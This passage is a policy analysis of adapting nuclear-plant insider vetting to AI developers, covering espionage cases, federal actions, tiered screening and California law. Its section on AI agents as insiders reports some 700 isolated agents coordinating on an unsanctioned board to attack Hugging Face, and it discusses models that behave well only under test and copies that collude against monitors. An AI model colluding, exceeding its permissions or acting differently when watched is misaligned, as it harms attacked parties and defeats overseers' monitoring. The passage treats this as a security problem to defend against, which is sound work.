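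ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device in executive room* describes further allegations from the complaint. Alfozan had searched OpenAI's internal systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms. Someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a recorder that runs continuously and how to encrypt a storage card. On October 5 he entered the room and inspected the area around the television. Later that day, security staff searched a bag he had left unattended and found his identification and a second, similar recorder.

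A court filing shows that the engineer had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Prosecutors have not alleged a motive or direction by a foreign government, and nothing released so far shows what the device captured. OpenAI says no model weights, source code or customer data left the company. A court has since ordered him to stay in custody.

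If the allegations are true, OpenAI's monitoring after hiring worked quite well, but its physical barrier worked badly. Staff found the device within about two days and had a suspect within a week. However, an engineer with no business in the room could get in more than once, and an ordinary employee could look up where executives would be meeting. A rule about who may enter a room, like a nuclear plant's access list for a vital area, is useful only if the door stays locked to everyone else.

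In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI. xAI competes with OpenAI, and its allegation is weaker evidence than a verdict, but the case illustrates that an insider could take stolen material to another American company.

Contractors are a risk too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. The group got in on the day of the model's limited release.

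### What developers disclose about their own checks

Developers publish more about controls on computers than about checks on people. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls when it adopted stronger protections for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. One control required two people to authorize access to model weights, so a dishonest employee could not reach them alone.

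But the policy behind those protections openly excluded more sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, including those who had access to the systems that handle weights or were working for a government. These were the people who could do the most damage. Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, who had no such access. It has since revised the policy.

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes two further measures. The company allows only approved programs to run on its machines, and it limits how much data can leave its network. The network enforces the data limit. Under a stricter standard, hardware would enforce it, so that someone who gained control of the network software could not lift it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also describes the gap between the company's current security and the security it wants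 within about a year.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires additional safeguards during development for models that reach or are likely to reach its "Critical" level, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes the policy for giving few details of those safeguards. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which staff could see or discuss certain projects, added fingerprint checks at some doors and kept some technology on computers without an internet connection.

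These measures limit what a trusted person can reach. They reveal little about how a company decides whom to trust in the first place. Outsiders generally cannot verify:

- how many people can read or copy the weights of the best models;
- what those people had to disclose when the company hired them, and whether anyone checked it;
- how often colleagues report worrying conduct, and how many people lose access as a result;
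- whether contractors go through the same screening as employees.

Nuclear plants don't publish most of these numbers either, but anyone can read the NRC's rule, and NRC inspectors can open a sample of the files. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders, but the law does not specify what checks they must run on staff.

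*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the best available outside estimate, a rough one that puts the leading companies at about the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. The levels run from SL1, which stops amateur hackers, to SL5, which might stop the most capable intelligence agencies. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, but not a government that makes a serious effort. The rating should carry limited weight because it is one writer's judgment, not the result of an audit. It also treats insiders and governments as separate threats, although an intelligence agency could recruit an employee instead of breaking in.

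Some of this secrecy is arguably reasonable, because a company that published which employees can reach its weights would give a foreign agency a list of people to approach. The NRC withholds details of security findings for a similar reason. But a company could disclose the number of people with access without naming them, or let an outside auditor see the information it withholds.

### What the US government did in 2026

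The government's strongest action was a license requirement unrelated to any employee's conduct. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a license to provide two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it could not screen users by nationality. Anthropic also had to shut its own foreign employees out of the models. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation.

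The legal basis was export control. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If a researcher from India opens a controlled file in San Francisco, for example, that counts as an export to India. Defense and semiconductor companies have worked with this rule for decades.

Restricting access by nationality is a crude defense against insiders. The export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, and Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first upload. The June letter would have left someone in his position with full access while cutting off thousands of colleagues who had done nothing wrong. According to Just Security, which cites The Information, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of US developers from the most advanced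 models. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, a week before the letter, took a gentler approach. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and testing the companies' defenses.

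Under the memorandum, companies may decline help, and agencies may offer other kinds of help instead of vetting. The memorandum doesn't specify what help with vetting would involve, so it could mean a full federal investigation of an applicant or only a watchlist search. The deadline passed on October 3, and it is unclear whether any developer has received help with vetting.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, discussed having outside security auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check compliance, according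 to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. His reported remarks concerned product safety, not employee vetting, but he is well placed to raise vetting because he also directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

### Vetting by the company, graded by role

A Just Security article proposes that developers adapt the technology control plan, which defense contractors use to manage deemed exports. The plan sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce Department guidance lists six elements of a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

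The screening would depend on what a person can reach.

| Access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking ability | A review of substantial contacts with certain foreign countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and the factors the government weighs for clearances, such as foreign influence and debt |

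The contacts review comes from the export rules for weapons. It covers regular travel to the listed countries, continuing ties to their agents, and business or financial links there, so a person's citizenship alone does not decide the outcome. Under the plan, the company would also log what staff type into internal models and how the models respond, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any company file.

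The SL5 Standard for AI Security, which the SL5 Task Force is drafting for AI developers that want to reach RAND's top security level, proposes a similar gradation. According to Just Security, it combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's security levels, told AI Frontiers that such measures would apply only to small groups. Most work at an AI developer does not require reading the full weights of its best model.

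There is a good case for this approach. It concentrates effort on the few people who could do the most harm, and a company can start immediately without waiting for Congress. Companies judge people by their contacts and conduct, which matters in a field so dependent on immigrants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, found in 2023 that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad.

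A contacts review might also have worked better than a criminal record check in the Ding case, since Ding was negotiating with a Chinese company from 2022. But he hid those talks, and a questionnaire depends on honest answers unless someone checks them. The plan's other weakness is that it comes from export control and so focuses on foreign persons. An American with a grudge, a drug problem or an offer from a rival may get less attention. A developer could fix this by applying the same three tiers to everyone, whatever their nationality.

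No outsider checks whether the company does this well, either. The last of the six elements is self-evaluation, and a company rushing to hire researchers has the same conflict of interest as a plant that needs electricians for an outage. Employment law also complicates the screening, especially in California, where most leading developers have their headquarters.

### Government help and RAND's four approaches

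An applicant with a clean credit report and good references may still be working for a foreign intelligence service, and a company doesn't have access to what US intelligence agencies know about that person. Government assistance could close this gap. Under a proposal in Just Security, agencies would keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

A nuclear worker can dispute the FBI record that a licensee relies on, but an AI researcher who received an unexplained negative recommendation from an agency would have no stated reason to dispute, and the company would be unlikely to ignore the recommendation. If agencies wrongly recommended against 1% of 2,000 people they screened, 20 honest researchers could lose their work without learning why.

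*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), treats government help with vetting as part of a wider choice about oversight. The researchers studied seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and then compared four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
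|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with voluntary help from the government | Low | Low | Low |

These are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and each approach has advantages. Legal standards would cover every high-risk developer, including any that would rather not take part, and Mitch and colleagues consider them the best hope of protecting against foreign governments. Federal purchasing rules need no new law from Congress, and a company that dislikes the terms can give up the contracts. An industry body would write requirements that engineers can follow, and companies tend to take their own rules more seriously. Voluntary cooperation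 places almost no burden on companies and can begin at once.

Mitch and colleagues list access to government vetting programs under their fourth approach, which they rate lowest for security. NSPM-11 is therefore the weakest of the four options in RAND's terms, though further steps could follow. Mitch and colleagues tie the choice to how dangerous one expects AI to become. People who think a stolen model could cause a catastrophe should prefer legal standards, while those who expect more ordinary harms may reasonably accept weaker measures.

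None of these four approaches is presented as the NRC model. RAND drew on the nuclear industry as one of its cases, but its proposed legal regime would rest on a new institute in the Commerce Department, with audits, inspections and the power to suspend operations. Just Security bases its templates on export control and security clearances, and AI Frontiers draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project. The NRC model resembles RAND's first approach combined with graded vetting by the company.

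### Clearances for AI staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for "extreme" vetting of AI staff, including security clearances and constant monitoring. The argument for such vetting is the scale of the espionage threat. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable espionage organizations have more than 1,000 staff and can run operations for years, recruiting agents at every level of a company while their hackers attack its network. A personnel office cannot counter that with a credit report and three references. Federal investigators can interview neighbors, examine many years of finances and compare the results with intelligence files, and people who pass stay under continuous review.

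Cleared workers would also benefit, because researchers at AI companies have no right today to the kind of hearing that defense contractors' employees can usually get when they lose a clearance.

The main objection is that AI developers would lose researchers. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers came from China, and non-citizens are generally ineligible for a clearance. The check can take months or even years, while a competitor can make an offer in a week. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup. He was talking about isolation, not clearances, but researchers who dislike polygraph tests could also leave for a startup.

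The number of people excluded depends on how many need a clearance. Suppose that 40% of a developer's 3,000 technical staff are not US citizens. Requiring clearances for all 3,000 would exclude 1,200 people. Requiring them only for the 50 who can copy weights would exclude about 20, whom the company could move to other work. Almost all of the disagreement about clearances is about how many people should need one. Someone who thinks training methods are as valuable as weights will want to clear hundreds of people, since many researchers know the methods.

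Clearances also fail to stop some insiders. Edward Snowden held one when he copied a vast number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. USIS, the contractor later accused of skipping quality reviews, had done his most recent background investigation. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that the agency responded by treating every individual as a possible risk. It required two authorized people to approve sensitive actions, watched for unusual behavior and ran independent audits. An AI developer could adopt all three measures without requiring security clearances.

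## Adapting the nuclear model to an AI developer

No law requires an AI developer to follow section 73.56, so a company can adopt only the parts that suit it. Unlike an AI developer, a nuclear licensee has a license to lose, a regulator that inspects it, staff who mostly work at one site, and equipment that nobody can copy.

A hypothetical AI developer has 4,000 staff. Sixty can move raw weights, another 600 can use unreleased models or change safeguards, and the remaining 3,340 can do none of these things. The nuclear provisions compared here are in force, except those from the NRC's June 2026 proposal.

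The case for borrowing from nuclear power rests on the two industries having similar stakes. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, calls both "security-critical" because the worst event in either could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, he cites a 1975 NRC report with an upper estimate of 3,000 early deaths. For AI, he relies on expert warnings and accepts that the systems available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger. Similar stakes justify similar effort but not the same measures, because stealing a model and sabotaging a reactor involve different methods.

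### Who can copy, as well as who can act

The nuclear rule covers people who can act on plant systems electronically. An AI developer can adopt this provision almost unchanged, but it also needs to cover people who can only read data, because they can steal what they read. This adds staff who run backups, administrators who hold emergency passwords, data center technicians, and some employees of the cloud company that owns the servers. The developer should also cover the people who grant access, as plants do.

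The company should count the accounts that could copy the weights today without anyone else's help, rather than count job titles. It can then reduce that number or require a second person to approve each transfer.

| Arrangement | Chance that the company employs enough thieves to do it |
|---|---|
| 60 people, each able to copy alone | 5.8% |
| The same 60, after vetting that removes half of all thieves | 3.0% |
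| 20 people, each able to copy alone, no better vetting | 2.0% |
| 60 people, any two of whom must act together | 0.17% |
| Two-person approval and the better vetting | 0.04% |

Cutting the access list to 20 people does more than vetting that works half the time, and half is a generous estimate. The figures for two-person approval are too optimistic, because an intelligence agency that has recruited one employee may recruit a second, and a thief may trick an honest colleague into approving a transfer. Even so, a developer should spend first on shortening the list and requiring two-person approval, and then vet whoever remains. A nuclear plant has less room to restrict access, because workers need it to repair equipment such as pumps.

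In June 2026 the NRC proposed a lighter program for plants with no achievable target set, and AI developers could adopt a similar rule. A developer could relax its checks if it proved that its hardware made it impossible for any employee to extract the weights. As at a plant, the proof could not depend on anyone noticing the attempt. Few companies could prove this soon, because hardware has flaws and its designers would know them best.

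### Background checks without the FBI

Most of the nuclear background investigation carries over. A developer can ask for consent, verify identity, contact employers from the past three years, call references and treat a false answer as grounds for refusing access. For researchers, a doctoral supervisor or a co-author is a better reference than a neighbor. The questionnaire should also ask about outside jobs, shares in private companies and offers from foreign recruitment programs, and the company should check the answers against business registers. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing trade secrets, had founded a company that Google did not know about.

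An AI developer could not use the FBI fingerprint check without a law authorizing it. The developer would instead have to rely on a commercial search of court records by name and date of birth, which is easier to evade and can return a stranger's records.

State law adds further limits, especially in California. Just Security explains that under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

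His objection applies to only part of the screening. The nuclear rule also requires consent and lets applicants review and correct the information a licensee collects, and plants have screened workers this way for decades. Only information from intelligence agencies needs to stay secret. Under Just Security's proposal, the government would hold that information, and the company could show applicants everything else.

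Other California rules affect what goes in the file:

- Most employers may ask about convictions only after a conditional job offer, and must then consider how the offense relates to the job.
- They may not ask about an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending. A nuclear-style duty to report every arrest would therefore need narrowing.
- Investigation firms generally may not report convictions more than seven years old, with an exception where a government regulator requires the check. A nuclear reviewing official must evaluate the whole record, however old.
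- Employers may use credit reports only for certain jobs, which include those with access to trade secrets. The 660 people with sensitive access would probably qualify, but most of the other 3,340 would not.

These rules protect people with old convictions from permanent exclusion, which is a good reason not to remove them for all 4,000 staff. They reduce security only slightly, since an old theft conviction is weak evidence that someone will steal a model.

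### Researchers from abroad

At a nuclear plant, the main question about foreign workers is whether their identity and immigration status are genuine. An AI developer employs many more foreign workers, often in its most sensitive jobs, so a citizenship requirement would do it much more harm.

Current export rules already require developers to sort staff by nationality to some extent. According to Just Security, a developer can release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. The government's policy is to deny licenses to share weapons-related technical data with Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping them out of work designed to draw weapons information out of a model instead of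 barring them from models altogether.

Beyond those rules, a company that prefers citizens takes a legal risk. Federal law bars discrimination by national origin, and generally bars rejecting permanent residents and refugees because they are not citizens. It makes exceptions where a law, a regulation or a government contract requires citizenship. A company that asks about foreign contacts is safer asking everyone the same questions.

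Fair questions about foreign ties can still lead to unfair conclusions. The Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and ended it in February 2022, after critics accused it of treating ordinary academic ties as suspicious. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A reviewing official at an AI developer should therefore give more weight to concealing a tie than to having one. A researcher who leaves out a company directorship gives the developer more reason to worry than one who lists a cousin at a Chinese university.

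### Psychological and drug tests

An AI developer should drop the standard psychological test, even for the 60 people who can move weights. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of people, it would send about 33 of the 660 to an interview, and it does not measure loyalty. The best argument for keeping it is that nuclear plants interview everyone in a critical job function, and moving weights is as critical as most of those jobs. But plants do this to find unstable people who might harm a reactor, while the bigger danger at a developer is a stable person with an offer from elsewhere.

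A developer would also find the test harder to justify legally, because no federal regulation requires it. A California employer that requires a medical examination after a job offer must show that the examination relates to the job and meets a business necessity. Federal law applies a similar test to examinations of existing employees, who would make up most of the 660 when the program began. In 1991 a California appeals court ruled against the retailer Target for giving applicants for store guard jobs a test that asked about religion and sexuality. Target settled before the state's highest court decided the case. An employer can still require an examination when someone's conduct gives it a specific reason.

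AI developers should also drop random drug testing from the model. A reactor operator who is high can cause an accident within minutes, whereas other people and automated tests can check a programmer's change before it takes effect. Drug tests would also do little to stop deliberate thieves, and researchers who dislike the policy can work for a competitor.

California's constitutional right to privacy binds private employers, and the state's courts have mostly accepted random drug tests only for work where impairment is dangerous. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bars most private employers from testing at random. Since 2024, California has also stopped most employers from punishing workers for using cannabis off the job or for failing a test that detects only inactive traces of it. The state makes exceptions where federal law requires testing, so nuclear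 plants can continue testing. A developer could still test a data center electrician who appears drunk on arriving at work.

The developer could borrow one idea from the fatigue rules and limit how many nights in a row anyone is on call to approve transfers. Two-person approval depends on an alert second person, and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. for the fourth night running may approve a request without checking it carefully.

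### Observation where people argue and work from home

Behavioral observation should be the center of the program, as it is at a nuclear plant. It is harder at an AI developer because stealing a file leaves the original in place. Someone notices within minutes when a turbine is drained of oil, but nobody notices a copied file unless a log records the copying and a person or program reads the log. Colleagues are better at noticing other signs, such as a badge in use while its owner is in China. A company needs both logs and reports from colleagues, and one official who sees both. A large download may look routine to the security team until a colleague mentions that the person is secretly starting a company.

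The official also needs to act faster than their counterpart at a plant. CERT researchers have found that employees who steal intellectual property often do so shortly before they leave. The developer should therefore end an employee's access to sensitive files on the day they resign and review their previous month of activity.

Remote work weakens observation but does not rule it out, since section 73.120 already allows observation by video. The NRC's 2026 proposals would expand remote assessments of fitness for work, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*. Still, a manager who sees someone on video for half an hour a week will miss a good deal. The 60 people who can move model weights should do that work on site.

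Another part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal offers a model for protecting documents. Plants now have to keep safeguards information, their sensitive but unclassified security material, on standalone computers. The proposal would let staff view it over a network through a virtual desktop, which displays a file without storing it on the user's machine. An AI developer could do the same with notes on training methods. Someone could still photograph the screen, but only slowly, one page at a time.

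AI companies also have a habit of open argument that nuclear plants lack. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. A checklist that treated hostility to authority as a warning sign would have flagged nearly the whole company. A coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has since cited several whistleblower accounts in urging the Senate to regulate AI. An observation program that silenced such people would harm safety more than it helped security.

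The developer should therefore state in writing that criticizing management, opposing a model's release, organizing a union, and reporting a danger to the government do not count as concerns. This still leaves hard cases, because someone who believes a model is dangerous might copy internal documents to prove it. The company may treat the copying as a breach, but the official should first check whether the law protects what the person did with the documents.

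### The checks for each group and the yearly workload

| Check | 60 who can move weights | 600 with unreleased models or safeguards | Other 3,340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employment and references | Every employer for 3 years | The nuclear standard for 3 years | Ordinary hiring check |
| Court records | Yes | Yes | Where the job justifies it |
| Credit report | At the start and every 3 years | At the start | No |
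| Outside work and foreign contacts | Yearly declaration, which the company verifies | Yearly declaration, with a sample verified | Conflicts of interest only |
| Observation training | Yearly, with real cases | Yearly | Short course on joining |
| Need for access | Reapproved monthly | Reapproved every 3 months | Reviewed on a change of job |
| Full recheck | Every 3 years | Every 5 years | None |

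Everyone has a duty to report, including the 3,340 people, because a thief's friends may work anywhere in the company. The recheck intervals come from the eCFR text of section 73.56.

The company rechecks the 60 people every three years and the 600 every five years, which comes to 140 rechecks a year. If each takes six hours, the total is 840 hours, less than half of one employee's working year. Rechecking all 4,000 staff every five years would mean 800 rechecks a year, mostly of people who could not take anything important. Reapproving the access lists requires about 3,100 yes-or-no decisions a year, which the managers concerned can share.

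If the company vets all 660 people in the first year, the number of rechecks will at first be uneven rather than close to the average each year. The 60 people rechecked every three years will all be due in the fourth year, and the 600 rechecked every five years will all be due in the sixth. The company can avoid this by rechecking some people early, a third of the 60 and a fifth of the 600 each year.

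Turnover has a larger effect. If 15% of each group leaves every year, the company must vet about 99 newcomers a year, while rechecks fall to about 86 a year because only 44% of newcomers to the larger group would stay long enough for a five-year check. Many researchers change employers more often than that. For most of the 600, the yearly declaration and the quarterly review of whether they still need access would therefore matter more than the recheck.

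### Losing access without losing a career

A nuclear worker who loses access usually loses the job. An AI developer can move someone who loses access to model weights into the kind of work that 3,340 colleagues already do without it. Mistakenly denying access therefore does less harm, so the company can act on weaker evidence. The transfer may still hurt the employee, since the most sensitive projects carry prestige and sometimes better pay.

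The nuclear review procedure needs one change for AI developers, because few AI researchers have a union contract that provides for arbitration, and most can be fired without cause. A developer could promise in its employment contracts that an outside reviewer will settle disputed facts within, for example, 30 days, while the developer still judges the risk.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows why an independent reviewer may be useful. He says the company told him that a memo he had sent its board about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal, which it attributed to a leak. People outside the company can't tell who is right, but an independent reviewer with access to the internal messages could. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company would benefit from such a review as much as he would.

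### No shared database for now

The nuclear industry's shared database stops a rejected worker from starting afresh at the next plant. AI developers have the same problem, since an engineer fired for copying files can join a rival the following week. Without a statute, a shared database for AI developers would raise several legal questions.

Antitrust law could be an obstacle to AI developers sharing a database of access decisions. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Intel and other technology companies over promises not to recruit each other's staff, and some of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their workers. Sharing access decisions is different from agreeing not to hire, and the database's security purpose would count in its favor. But if companies always rejected people whom a rival had denied access, a court might infer an agreement not to hire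 them. A company could also record a denial out of spite against an engineer who was about to leave.

California also has a rule against blacklisting. An employer may truthfully explain why someone left when another employer asks, but volunteering the explanation can count as evidence of a violation. A standing database would make the explanation available to all its users, whether or not they had asked. Its operator would probably also be a consumer reporting agency under federal law, with duties to keep entries accurate and investigate disputes. Those duties would make the database fairer to workers but more expensive to run.

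Developers can get most of the benefit of the nuclear industry's shared database without building one. When someone applies for sensitive work, the new employer can ask the applicant to sign a consent form, then ask the previous employer only whether it removed the person's access for cause. The nuclear industry needs a database because tens of thousands of contractors move between dozens of plants. Six leading AI developers would need only 15 agreements between pairs of companies, or one common form. Before they start, the companies could ask the Justice Department for its view through its existing procedure for such requests.

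### AI agents that act as insiders

Section 73.56 covers "individuals", meaning people. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, and a developer may run thousands of agents on its internal systems. An agent with the right permissions can copy a file, change a safeguard or contact another computer just as an engineer can. It has no fingerprints or former employers to check, and the threat of prison cannot deter it.

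One answer is to treat the agent as a tool and hold the person who started it responsible. The agent should have no more access than that person, and the logs should record both. This works for theft by a human insider, who might otherwise use an agent to hide their own part in it, but it works badly when the agent does something nobody asked for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack.

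Agents therefore need their own version of access authorization. Several nuclear elements have a counterpart.

| For a person | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Proof of identity | A digital fingerprint of the exact model, instructions and tools |
| Employment history | The record of what that version did on earlier tasks |
| Psychological assessment | Repeated tests of how it behaves when it could break the rules |
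| Monthly review of need | Permission that expires when the task ends |
| Observation by colleagues | Logs, automatic monitors and human review |
| Administrative withdrawal | Automatic suspension within seconds |

In some ways an agent is easier to vet than a person, because a developer can run the same agent 300,000 times. If it never breaks the rules in those runs, its true violation rate is probably below one in 100,000. That may still not be low enough, because at a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean ten violations a day.

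The result also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. A model that can recognize a test may behave well only there. People do this too, but unlike 1,200 separate applicants, copies of a model share the same faults, so they can fail together. The duty to report one another, which is the core of the nuclear program, gives little protection if the observers tend to join in the misconduct. Monitoring should therefore include people, a differently trained model, and simple rules that no model can alter.

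A new version of a model may behave differently from the old one, so the developer should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or gives it new tools. The most dangerous permission is the ability to move raw weights out of the company's systems on one's own. No agent needs it, and refusing it to all agents is simpler than vetting them, so the list of 60 should contain only people.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which proposes a more drastic form of withdrawal (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. The bill covers models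 that could cause catastrophic harm, but it would not settle which agents a company should trust with ordinary internal access, where an incident may begin.

### What only a statute could change

A developer could adopt most of this design by itself. A few elements need legislation:

- FBI fingerprint checks, and the FBI's Rap Back alerts about new arrests. A state law can also open fingerprint checks to an industry, if the federal government approves it.
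- A shared record of refusals with protection from antitrust suits. Congress gave similar protection in 2015 to companies that share information about cyber threats.
- Exemption from California's disclosure rules for counterintelligence checks.
- A right to outside review for workers whose contracts do not provide one.
- Coverage of developers that would rather not take part.

Just Security recommends that Congress override only the relevant state procedures, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. At the imaginary developer, this change would affect at most 660 people and would not change anyone else's rights. A statute that defined sensitive work loosely could cover all 4,000. Companies would have a reason to define it loosely, since weaker employment rules would also make ordinary hiring easier.

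A statute could also set the order in which vetting rules take effect. In the nuclear industry, Congress required fingerprinting five years before the NRC required the rest of the checks. If Congress opened FBI records to AI developers without requiring a review procedure, workers would face vetting without the protections that nuclear workers have.

### Who would check the developer

The nuclear audit cycle would suit an AI developer well. Independent auditors would examine the developer's program every two years and its outside screening firms every year, sometimes unannounced. They could read all 60 files on the people who can move model weights and a random sample of 60 from the other 600 files. If 5% of those 600 files lacked a required check, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The developer should pay the auditors a fixed fee rather than a fee per file.

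Auditors could also run a test that nuclear plants cannot, by asking a trusted employee to smuggle out a decoy file the size of a model. This would measure how well the company detects quiet theft, which a paperwork review cannot do.

An audit is useful only if someone acts on it. The NRC can suspend a plant's license, but an AI developer that ignores its auditor faces no immediate penalty. Even without an outside threat, developers have a strong incentive to protect their model weights, which are arguably their most valuable property. But the harm from a stolen model may fall mostly on other people, and a company rushing to release its next model may put off security work that slows it down.

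Mitch and colleagues found that effective security regimes depend on an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. None of the current candidates has all four.

| Overseer | Status in late 2026 | What it lacks for vetting |
|---|---|---|
| New federal regulator | Senate talks stalled in September | It does not exist yet |
| Private auditors under federal license | In House bills | Trained auditors and agreed standards |
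| California | Transparency act in force since January 2026 | Prescribed staff checks |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Reach beyond one state's law |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Legal force |

A federal regulator would come closest to the NRC model. Senators have considered a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A duty to take reasonable steps could cover vetting, but until a regulator defined those steps, a company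 could claim that a credit check and two references were reasonable.

House proposals rely on private auditors. A bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an earlier draft, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Some in the industry still objected, mainly to the audits and the data they would have to share.

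Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only through a federal judge, and only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, so the theft of a model's weights would not be enough by itself to justify stopping the model. The duties Baker Botts lists include testing, safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not staff vetting.

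These plans all assume that competent auditors exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal because it specifies the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. Vetting would have the same gap, since few people have audited who can copy a model, although a few firms know how to audit nuclear access programs.

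States have moved sooner. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists California's law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Because they check only compliance, these audits will examine vetting only as far as the law or the company's published commitments mention it. A developer could have its vetting program audited by including it in its published framework, which would make a broken promise easier to prove.

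The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 has no legal force. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The committee is the most useful of these for vetting, because it could receive audit findings that a chief executive would prefer to withhold. But the company chooses the auditor and can change what the auditor examines.

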